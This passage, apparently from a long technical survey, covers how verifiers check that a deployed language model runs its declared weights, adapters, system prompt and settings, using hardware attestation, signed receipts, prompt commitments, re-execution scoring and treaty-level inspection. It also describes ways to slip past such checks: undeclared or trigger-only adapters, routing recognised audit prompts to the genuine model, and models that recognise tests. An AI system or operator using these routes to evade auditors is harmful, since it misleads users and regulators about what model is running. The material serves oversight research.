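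### The Trusted Model Environment

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Duddu and He, describes a system that signs both missing items. The system is designed to answer questions about private data, such as medical notes, without revealing sensitive details. It runs an open-weight model with an adapter that Duddu and He trained to resist attempts to extract those details.

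Let θ be the base weights and the adapter together, *x* the private input, π the system prompt and *y* the model's output. Sign stands for a signature with a key that only the protected environment holds, and each signature includes a nonce from the verifier. The system produces

σ₁ = Sign(*H*(θ), nonce)

σ₂ = Sign(*H*(*x*), nonce)

σ₃ = Sign(*H*(π, σ₂, σ₁, *y*), nonce)

σ₁ identifies the weights and adapter, σ₂ fixes the private input without revealing it, and σ₃ links the system prompt, input, model and output. If the operator changes the system prompt, σ₁ and σ₂ are still valid, but the hash in σ₃ no longer matches the one a verifier computes from the approved prompt. A different adapter changes *H*(θ), but because θ has a single hash, the verifier would need separate hashes to tell whether the base weights or the adapter changed.

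The user may not receive *y* itself. Another model checks *y* for sensitive details, and a third model rewrites it if any are found. The system signs each of these steps too, together with σ₃, so a user who receives a rewritten answer can trace it back to the original output and system prompt. The formulas have no entry for sampling settings, steering vectors or trained prefixes, so the measured code has to fix or exclude them.

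Duddu and He measured the overhead with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using an Intel TDX environment and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds and was done once, at startup. Hardware signatures added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time of a question-answering task.

They reduced this further by signing answers in batches. The server hashes each person's question and answer together, builds a Merkle tree over these hashes, as Modelwrap does over a disk image, and has the hardware sign only the root. Each person receives the other hashes needed to recompute the root and check the signature, which would be ten hashes in a batch of 1,024 people. If the server also mixes a random value into each person's hash, the hashes reveal nothing about other people's questions.

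The environment can also create its own signing key, have the hardware attest to that key once, and use it for all later signatures. In the question-answering task, this cut the added time to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

The percentages are low partly because the rest of the system is slow. The models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question, and the check for sensitive details took another 8.6 seconds. In a related task with two participants, hardware signing took about 10 milliseconds per participant, which would be about 0.5% of a two-second answer. So signing each answer should add little delay even in an ordinary chat service.

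### A private adapter on a rented machine

In some services the adapter is a trade secret. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service for a client with a confidential prompt and a company with a private adapter. Both use a cloud machine whose operator they do not trust, and neither wants to show its secret to the other. The base model is public. Each party checks the machine before releasing anything:

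1. The client and the adapter's owner open separate encrypted connections, and each sends a random challenge.
2. The service answers each with an attestation. The report's free field holds a hash of the challenge, the connection's public key, the session number, the party's role, the name of the workload and the machine's startup log.
3. Each party checks that the hardware has current security updates, that the startup log and software match the versions it approved, and that the public key is the one its own connection uses.
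4. The owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the service loads it.
5. The client sends the prompt and receives the answer.

Including the public key guards against an impostor who forwards a genuine attestation from another machine. The impostor lacks the matching private key, which never leaves the protected environment, so it cannot complete the connection.

The service also has to use the same bytes that it checked. The cloud operator controls the disk, and could present the genuine file while the service computes its hash, then a different file when the inference library opens the same path. Tinfoil's Modelwrap prevents this by checking every disk read. Li and colleagues instead copy each file into protected memory, hash the copy, and pass it to the inference library, which never reopens the file. They do this for the base weights, tokenizer, settings and adapter, and never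 write the decrypted adapter to disk. The copies have to fit in memory, and with an 8-billion-parameter model the machine used 29.3 of its 32 GiB.

Even the right adapter can be loaded without having any effect, because serving software multiplies an adapter's contribution by a scale λ:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + λ*BAx*

In the earlier 2-by-2 example, where the scale λ was 1, the adapter moved the output from (1, 2) to (1, 3). If λ is 0, the output stays at (1, 2), even though the adapter's file and hash are the same. The service therefore checks the scale as well as the names and shapes of the adapter's matrices. In a small test with two prompts, the normal scale changed the output, while a scale of zero gave exactly the text the model produced with the adapter switched off.

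Li and colleagues tested three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On 400 dialogue turns, 100 summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes, the protected service produced the same tokens as an ordinary server program on the same machine, so the checks did not alter the answers. In separate tests, the loader rejected adapter packages with the wrong identifier, hash, key or size. On the larger of two test machines, the protocol added about a quarter of a second per request.

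Running on a CPU was a much larger drawback. In a speed comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model, the protected CPU took 15.1 seconds to generate an answer, while an H20 GPU in confidential mode took 0.41 seconds. The GPU ran only the speed comparison, without the two-party release of secrets.

In the same comparison, the GPU and the CPU ran the same program, weights and adapter, and gave identical text for 396 of 400 prompts. In the other four, small rounding differences probably changed which of two nearly tied tokens scored higher. A signature can record which text a machine produced, but another machine that correctly runs the same computation may produce slightly different text, which complicates checks that rerun it.

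### Requests that pass through other companies

Many requests pass through companies that have no trusted hardware. AEX, a protocol Guan proposed in March 2026 for signing the link between a request and its response, works with existing services because it requires only an issuer with a signing key. Guan acknowledges that the signature does not rule out hidden prompts or hidden retrieval, since a dishonest issuer could add either and still sign. The Trusted Model Environment keeps the signing key inside the protected environment, so a verifier who has audited the measured code can establish that π is the system prompt the model received.

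AEX does help when the travel company adds demonstrations to a customer's question before forwarding it. The company can sign a receipt that links *r*₀, a commitment to the original request, to *r*₁, a commitment to the rewritten one. The model provider checks the receipt and includes it in the signed response. The customer's software recomputes *r*₀ from the customer's own words and follows the link to *r*₁. The customer then knows that the company changed the request, though not necessarily how. If the company changes the request without a receipt, an honest provider signs the changed request, and the customer's software finds a mismatch.

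Guan warns that a valid receipt does not mean the change is reasonable. The customer has to decide which companies to trust to rewrite requests. Hardware attestation and AEX can also work together, because a program in a protected environment can act as the issuer.

### Secret system prompts

An operator who wants to keep a system prompt private can publish a commitment to it. Duddu and He assume that the prompt's owner does this, so that users can compare the signed value with the published one. For this to work, the hash in σ₃ has to include a commitment to the prompt instead of its text, because a user who doesn't have the text cannot recompute a hash that includes it.

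A plain hash may not keep a short prompt secret. Guan points out that an observer can guess a predictable request, hash the guess and compare. If an observer suspects that the operator uses one of 1,000 common instructions, a laptop can try them all in well under a second. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value *r*:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ π)

The observer would then have to guess *r* as well. The operator has to reuse *r* until the prompt changes, because a new *r* would change *c* and look like a new prompt.

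The commitment reveals nothing about the prompt's contents to the public, but an auditor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The operator gives the auditor *r* and π. The auditor then recomputes *c*, tests the model with that prompt, and publishes the results next to *c*. Users can then check that their answers came from the prompt the auditor tested.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to do this without trusted hardware. The provider publishes one commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and produces a zero-knowledge proof for individual responses. The proof checks only a random sample of the model's computation, and the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of it. But the hidden prompts are small enough for every proof to check them in full, so a provider cannot use a different system prompt and still match the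 commitment.

These proofs are slow. One took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song has also not yet completed the argument that this version reveals nothing about the secrets.

### When a harmless edit voids an approval

The main objection to signing so much is that approvals would expire constantly. In Li and colleagues' tests, an automatic system update changed three entries in their cloud machine's startup log. The verifier then withheld the adapter's key because the log no longer matched the approved one, even though the hardware was fully up to date and nothing suggests that the update was harmful.

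Adding the system prompt and adapter to the record would make such refusals more common. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems in 2026 lists three changes within about six weeks, counting only those that caused complaints. If every change required a new audit, operators might delay security fixes, or verifiers might start approving new hashes without looking at them.

One answer is a list of approved hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a scheme in which a trusted authority publishes the values that have a desired property, and the verifier accepts any machine whose measurement is on the list. Imamura gives an example from Linux, which can log the hash of each file a machine opens. A verifier can use these hashes to accept any approved version of a program and reject versions with known flaws. Adding a version to the list requires no change to the machines.

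Someone still has to examine each version before it goes on the list. Approving components separately also leaves most combinations untested. A list with three adapters, five system prompts and four server versions has 12 entries but permits 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 configurations. An adapter and a prompt that are each safe with the tested defaults may not be safe together, much as separately trained caches interfered with one another. Listing whole configurations would avoid this problem but could take up to 60 entries.

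The operator can instead run measured code that permits only certain changes. *Parma* (2023) applies this idea to containers, the packages in which cloud customers run their software. The customer writes a policy stating which actions the software managing the containers may take, and the attestation covers the policy. The software checks the policy before each action and refuses any action the policy does not allow.

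The argument for this design is inductive. The attestation establishes that the machine starts in an approved state, and the policy permits only approved steps from any approved state, so the machine is still in an approved state after every step. The verifier therefore does not need a new attestation each time. The argument holds only if the policy is sound and nothing can change the machine except through it.

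An operator could extend the method to system prompts. A policy might fix the whole prompt except for the date, which measured code fills in. An auditor could test a few dozen dates and reasonably expect similar results from the others. A policy that permits any edit of up to 30 words would be nearly worthless, because a few sentences were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. The auditor has to vouch for every configuration the policy permits, so a looser policy requires more testing.

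Imamura's certificates offer a third option, in which the verifier approves a property instead of a hash. Imamura credits Sadeghi and Stüble with setting out the general principle in 2004. For example, a verifier could accept any model with a certificate showing a score of at least 90% on a specified safety test. When the developer releases new weights, it reruns the test in a protected environment and gets a new certificate, so the verifier can keep the same rule even though the hash has changed.

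This requires computing time instead of human approval, and estimates of the cost vary widely. *Attestable Audits* reports that running benchmarks in a CPU-only environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a GPU with hardware protection, and their measurements and attestations added less than 11% overhead to common operations. With such hardware, an operator could afford to rerun a modest set of tests after every release.

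Certificates can also expire even if the model hasn't changed. If researchers find a flaw in the hardware that issued a certificate, the chip maker revokes the affected version, and the developer has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine. Imamura cites an attack that extracts attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could forge certificates, so Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the audits instead of the developer.

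### Whether a score survives a new prompt or adapter

Imamura suggests using these certificates for private language models. An audit program measures how well a weight file resists prompt injection, in which outside text causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The certificate ties the score to the weights' hash. Later, an open-source server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the verifier concludes that the running model has the certified resistance.

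That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The certificate shows that the weights reached the score with the prompt, settings and any adapter used in the audit, but the verifier compares only the weights' hashes.

*Attestable Audits* shows how much a score can depend on the rest of the configuration. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with no examples in the prompt. Meta's published score, with five examples, is 66.7%, and the paper attributes the difference to prompting. The scoring rule also matters. A compressed version of the model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% after the researchers excluded answers their software could not read.

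An adapter can move safety scores even more, in either direction. Duddu and He tested whether Gemma 2 9B would reveal sensitive details from a private database. Without the adapter, it revealed them word for word in 99% of adversarial tests, and with the adapter, in 23%. But when requests sought the details indirectly, for example by asking the model to spell them out, the adapter raised the rate from 61% to 89%. A certificate for the base weights would have overstated how often the adapted model leaked details in the first test and understated it in the second.

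Laminator's method of combining signatures has the same weakness when applied to language models. It links an accuracy score to an output by their shared model hash. The evaluation record that Chantasantitam and colleagues define also covers only the model, tokenizer, test questions and score. The measured test program may fix the evaluation prompt, but nothing in the record requires the deployed server to use the same one.

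Imamura acknowledges a similar problem in ordinary software. A program may load a shared library when it starts, and an update to the library can change the program's behavior without changing the audited file. Imamura's solution is to have the platform attest to the library separately. For a language model, the certificate would have to list the hashes of the adapter, system prompt and settings, and the server would have to report matching hashes.

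The certificate would then expire with each edit to the prompt, so the operator would want to certify several prompts at once. The operator could test every configuration on an approved list and publish the lowest score. Indira Saravanan and Fraser needed about 15 GPU-hours to test each small model on harmful questions. At that rate, the list with 60 configurations would take 900 GPU-hours, and one new system prompt would add 12 configurations, or 180 GPU-hours.

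## Re-running sampled outputs to check the declared configuration

Signed outputs require trust in the hardware that signs them. A verifier who has the model's weights can instead repeat some of the computation, a method called re-execution. The operator declares everything that should determine an answer: the weights, any adapter, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed. The verifier then picks a sample of answers, regenerates them on a trusted machine using the declared configuration, and compares the results with the originals.

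By re-running sampled requests, a verifier compares outputs instead of files, and so can detect changes that leave the weight hash the same. An undeclared adapter, steering vector or prompt should cause a mismatch if it changes the sampled answers enough. The verifier should choose the sample only after users have received their answers, and can use signed outputs to confirm what the server returned.

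Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while the verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note in *DiFR* (2025) that checking is often three to five times faster than generating.

### Why honest runs differ

Two correct runs of the same configuration may not match exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

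Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order in which they add numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. A user can therefore get a different answer to the same request when the server is busy, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Different GPUs and serving programs add further variation.

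Operators can remove much of this variation with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released such code, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, a widely used serving program. If the operator and verifier use this code on the same kind of hardware, the verifier can require an exact match. Many services use several kinds of GPU and their own software, so their verifiers must allow small differences.

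Adapters can add another source of variation. Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, traced one to the code that vLLM uses to compute *Ax*, the first step of a LoRA adapter. To save time, the GPU splits the sum into parts and adds each part to the total as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. When they repeated the same requests one at a time at temperature zero, the text changed in 17.30% of comparisons on GSM8K math problems and 14.96% on programming tasks. In 84 of the 2,700 math comparisons, the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

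Very small differences can have this effect. In one math problem, an intermediate value was −0.38574213 in one run and −0.38574225 in another. The two values fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so they became −0.38477 and −0.38672 in the 16-bit format the model uses. When the researchers changed only this value, a later token changed from "There" to "Each", and the final answer changed from 7, which was correct, to 8.

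Balusamy and Mohan wrote a replacement that still splits the sum but always adds the parts in the same order. Repeated runs then gave identical text. The replacement took 1.69% longer on average than the original code and was 19.2% faster than computing the sum without splitting it. But about 39% of answers changed when they processed the same requests in larger batches. An operator would also have to fix the batch size or make the rest of the model's code batch-invariant to re-execute outputs exactly.

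### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

When exact matches are not possible, the verifier needs to measure how far an answer departs from the declared configuration and decide how large a difference to accept. Token-DiFR, the first of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, does this using only the text and the random seed.

vLLM picks a token by adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total:

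*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* the temperature and *g*ᵢ the noise. The seed determines all the noise, so two machines with the same seed and the same logits pick the same token. The score for each token is

score = (highest total) − (total of the token the operator returned)

Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, "Lyon" has a logit of 4.0 and noise of 1.5, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the verifier expects "Lyon". The score is 0 if the operator returned "Lyon" and 0.3 if it returned "Paris". Rounding differences usually change the choice only when two totals are nearly tied, so an honest operator's scores are mostly zeros, with a few small positive values.

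To set a threshold, the verifier runs the declared configuration on machines it considers acceptable and records the scores. It then averages the operator's scores over many tokens and flags the operator if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of altered runs flagged against the share of honest runs flagged at each threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

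They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used two kinds of GPU and different ways of dividing the model among them. The altered runs had one of these changes:

- weights quantized to 4 or 8 bits
- a key-value cache stored in 8 bits
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- a stricter cutoff for improbable tokens
- the wrong random seed
- a simulated bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the 2 or 32 most probable

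The table gives the AUC for four of these changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

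The AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights is calculated across every threshold, including ones that would flag many honest operators. With only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest runs, the corresponding figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different kinds of machine and varied more. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

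The shared seed makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still check how improbable the tokens are on average under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized Llama model until this average matched the original model's. Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the quantization.

Sampling at temperature zero adds no noise, so the verifier does not need the seed. In November 2025, the researchers used this to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, and both used an older prompt template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference, although the researchers did not separate it from other causes. A dishonest operator could pass this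 check by using the declared configuration only for requests at temperature zero.

### Comparing the model's internal results

Tokens are a limited source of evidence because a changed model often picks the same ones. Even with 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens matched the verifier's. The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states instead. These have thousands of numbers per token, so the operator multiplies each hidden state *a* by a random matrix *P* with only a few rows and saves the short result, *Pa*. The verifier computes its own hidden state *â*, multiplies it by the same matrix and measures the distance between the two results:

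distance = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so hidden states that are far apart usually stay far apart. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed saving the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state once every 32 tokens. They chose the largest because rounding affects small numbers more. To avoid storing each number's position, TOPLOC finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and saves its coefficients. For example, if position 3 holds the value 7 and position 5 holds 11, the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 passes through both points, so the operator saves only 2 and 1. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic to avoid rounding. It takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192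 for the full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B.

The verifier recomputes the hidden state and compares the 128 numbers. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. An answer fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match. Ong and colleagues tested four models and got the results below.

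| What differed between operator and verifier | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| The model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC also caught every answer computed in 16-bit precision when the verifier expected 32-bit. It made no errors in any of these tests, but the researchers set the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics, so new data might give worse results. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision was small. Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less stored data than TOPLOC to detect an 8-bit cache with the same accuracy.

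Neither Activation-DiFR nor TOPLOC checks how the operator chose the tokens. An operator could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the declared model over the finished text and save the resulting hidden states. Adding Token-DiFR closes this gap, because the tokens must then also match those the declared model and seed would have produced.

### Adapters and steering vectors remain untested

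Neither study tested an undeclared adapter or steering vector, so their detection rates for quantization do not show how well these methods would catch a 26-byte TinyLoRA adapter. Quantization changes nearly every weight and affects nearly every answer, but an adapter that acts only on a trigger might leave all other answers the same. A verifier whose sample contained no trigger would then find nothing wrong.

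Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA fine-tuning in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and found it hard to detect with all three methods they compared. Those methods compare a service's answers at two different times without re-running them, so re-execution may detect it better.

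### What the verifier needs, and what can still pass

DiFR and TOPLOC both require the weights. Outsiders can use them to check services that run open-weight models, and a company can use them to check its own servers, but outsiders cannot check a model with private weights this way. Several designs try to get around this:

- In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the operator publishes a hash of the private weights and commits to the logits behind each answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.
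- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the operator record the results at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The client then recomputes chosen blocks inside a trusted execution environment. This also works for fine-tuned models.

A verifier can also save computing by checking only part of the computation behind each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to every intermediate result, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. The operator can produce this evidence in milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. But the main guarantee covers only models that behave very differently from the declared one, so a small adapter might go undetected.

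The verifier also needs the full prompt, including retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. To let someone else check an answer, the operator or user has to share that text, which may be private.

Rare changes can escape a sample. If an operator alters one answer in 10,000 and the verifier checks 1,000 random answers, the chance that the sample includes an altered one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

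The verifier would have to check about 30,000 answers to raise this to 95%. Even then, one altered answer might be too short to stand out from the noise, especially if the verifier averages its score with those of thousands of unaltered answers. If the change affects only one subject, checking more answers on that subject would help, but the verifier would have to know which subject.

Re-execution also does not show that a configuration is safe. If xAI had declared the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler, a verifier who regenerated Grok's posts with those instructions would have found a match. The auditor still has to read the declared prompt and test the model with it.

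### Tests that use only the answers

A user who has neither the weights nor the seed can still watch for changes in the model's outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At temperature zero, the model sometimes starts its answer with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, so the other stops appearing.

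In tests on nine open models, this method detected changes with an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers also monitored 53 public services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the company reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

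This method compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, not with those of a declared configuration. If the operator had loaded a hidden adapter before monitoring began and kept it in place, the test would detect no change. When the test detects a change, it does not show whether new weights, a new prompt or new software caused it. An operator may also recognize the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes providers that send known audit prompts to the genuine model and other requests to a cheaper one. The paper's test makes audit prompts harder to recognize by drawing new everyday questions for each audit.

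## Checks on approved models in laws and international agreements

An auditor who finds that a company has changed a tested model can withdraw the certificate. Governments that allow only approved models would need to detect such changes in data centers whose owners, including rival states, may want to hide them. Several proposals use hashes, signatures or re-execution to do this. Most of these proposals came from research on large training runs, whereas a small addition to an approved model takes little or no training.

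### Chips that run only certified programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that data center GPUs should run an AI program only if it is certified safe. Secure hardware would check that a rule is met before acting, an arrangement the paper calls a provable contract. The hardware could look for an approved signature, a zero-knowledge proof or a formal mathematical proof that comes with the program.

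The choice matters a great deal for changes outside the weights. A signature on a weight file shows that someone approved the file, and the file stays the same when an operator adds an adapter. A formal proof would instead establish what the program does. If *P* is the program and *S* the safety requirement, the proof shows that

*S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) holds for every input *x*

A system prompt or retrieved document is part of *x*, so the proof already covers it. If *P* can load adapters, they are inputs too, and the proof must hold for all of them. If *P* cannot load adapters, the operator has to change *P* to use one, and the old proof no longer applies.

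Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can easily prove such things about neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. People would still have to write *S*, with help from AI. That is fairly easy for a rule that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials, and much harder for a rule against catastrophic harm. Until such proofs exist for language models, a chip could check only that someone had approved the files, and the approval might cover just the base weights.

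### Snapshots that expose large training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives weight hashes a different job, which is to reveal how a chip's owner trained a model. A large model's weights take up the memory of many chips, so each chip holds a part of them. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random times, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip, saves a copy of its part of the weights to the owner's storage and records a hash of the copy. The owner cannot swap in fake weights beforehand without knowing when this will happen.
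2. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering.
3. For each hash, the owner supplies a record of the training run that produced those weights, including the settings, the training data in order and intermediate copies of the weights.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, they repeat short stretches of the training and check that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones.

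Inspectors can catch a large run by examining few chips. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an owner of 100,000 H100 chips continues a run until it has used twice that amount. Even at full speed, the second half would occupy about 3.8% of the chips for 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability 0.038 × 0.95, or about 3.6%. For 63 chips, the chance of finding evidence is

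1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 90%

Detecting smaller training runs requires more inspections. By Shavit's figures, this owner would face 771 inspections a year at that limit and about 24,300 if the limit were the size of GPT-3's training run. That run would take 3,640 days on one H100, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a key-value cache in 30 minutes on eight H100s, or one-sixth of a chip-day. Shavit excludes small-scale training and the fine-tuning of existing models from the scheme but acknowledges that both can cause serious harm.

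Training keeps changing the weights, so a snapshot from the middle of a run is strong evidence of that particular run. During inference the weights stay fixed, so every snapshot of the same part of the weights gives the same hash. Shavit suggests in a footnote that inspectors could check inference in a similar way, which would show that the approved base weights were in memory.

An adapter or trained prefix could be in memory alongside the base weights without being hashed, because the chip hashes only the regions that hold weights. Programs store weights in different places, so Shavit suggests recording the owner's claim about these regions with the compiled code so that inspectors can check the claim later. Inspectors would also need to check adapters and the key-value cache, which usually occupy separate regions.

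### Declared and undeclared uses of chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a framework that includes inference as well as training. Owners and users of large groups of AI chips would declare their models, data and code through technology that keeps the contents confidential. "Data" includes the prompts and outputs of a deployed model as well as its training data. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

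- **Accurate declarations.** The declared models and outputs came from the declared computation.
- **Compliant contents.** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
- **No hidden work on known chips.** The declared uses account for nearly all the computing that the known chips performed.
- **No hidden chips.** Nobody has a large undeclared data center or scattered collection of chips.

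A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks. If the checks would catch a violation with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 60% and 99%, a careful violator chooses the route with a 60% chance of detection, so the higher chances on the other three routes provide little assurance.

One way to check declarations is a workload certificate, which a chip signs to record how it produced a result. For example, it could state that a given model produced a given text from a given input. To stop the operator from deleting certificates or declining to make them, Baker and colleagues would use secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would also have to recognize weights and data that the operator had disguised, which remains an unsolved problem.

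"Verifying International Agreements on AI" treats current AI chips as too insecure to rely on in a dispute between states, so it describes five other kinds of evidence: devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Power sensors are a poor way to find an adapter, because the extra computing it requires would be smaller than the measurement error. An engineer who loaded the adapter could report it, and this would require no new technology.

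The framework covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Training an adapter takes far less computing than that, but running a popular service on the adapted model may well take more. The verifier could then check the service's declared outputs even though the training was too small to monitor. Whether the check reveals the adapter depends on what the operator must declare. Baker and colleagues require operators to declare model weights, but treaty drafters would have to specify that these include adapters.

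### Permitting inference but restricting training

Some proposed agreements would halt the development of more capable AI while letting companies keep running the models they have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify one such agreement, which would prohibit large-scale training but allow inference on existing models. One option is to let chips run only models on an approved list. Scher notes that chips would then have to attest to a model's identity, which is hard because today's AI software and hardware are largely proprietary. The closest precedent, the digital rights management technology publishers use to prevent unauthorized copying, has a poor record.

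Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained gains in ability. This could catch an adapter that makes a model better at mathematics, as TinyLoRA did, if the verifier tests the adapted model on the right subject. Scher treats such results as a reason to investigate, since the science of testing is immature and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had earlier proposed running a model in a trusted execution environment during both testing and deployment, so that a verifier could check that the code and weights were the same. It also proposed slow network links between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Text can pass through such links, but large training runs need to exchange far more data. An operator could still train an adapter inside one group, since Eyuboglu and colleagues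 used only eight GPUs.

A broader rule would require approval of the whole AI system. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the example of an agreement under which developers commit to every saved version of a model, its scaffolding (the software that connects it to tools and other programs) and everything else they use for inference. The agreement would permit only approved combinations of model and scaffolding, even for a company's internal use.

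Cankaya's proposed check does not require trust in the AI chips. Devices on the network links hash all traffic into and out of a group of a few hundred chips. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data inside a sealed room in the data center. Separate computers, some trusted by the verifier and others by the operator, re-execute the declared work there, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

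An adapter file that arrives over the network would be in this record. An adapter that the operator trained inside the group might never cross a monitored link, but the verifier could notice that the declared configuration did not reproduce the outputs. The 26 bytes of a TinyLoRA adapter could arrive inside an ordinary request, although the server would also need code to expand and apply them. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft, and engineers have yet to build a complete version and test it against attacks.

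Few of the proposed agreements include checks this detailed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures for monitored facilities into 15 categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, and three include re-running declared work. None of the categories specifically concerns adapters, prompts or retrieval indexes, though inspectors or re-running the work could cover them.

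Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as violations require less computing. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but eight H100s could sit in an ordinary office. Monitoring every large data center would therefore not prevent someone from training an adapter elsewhere and bringing it to where the approved model runs, so the verifier has to look for it there.

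### One approved model and three additions

Suppose an agreement approves a model by its weight hash and permits anyone to run it. An operator then makes one of three additions without changing the weight file. The table assumes the operator does not declare the addition.

| Addition | Gradient training? | Where the operator keeps it | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
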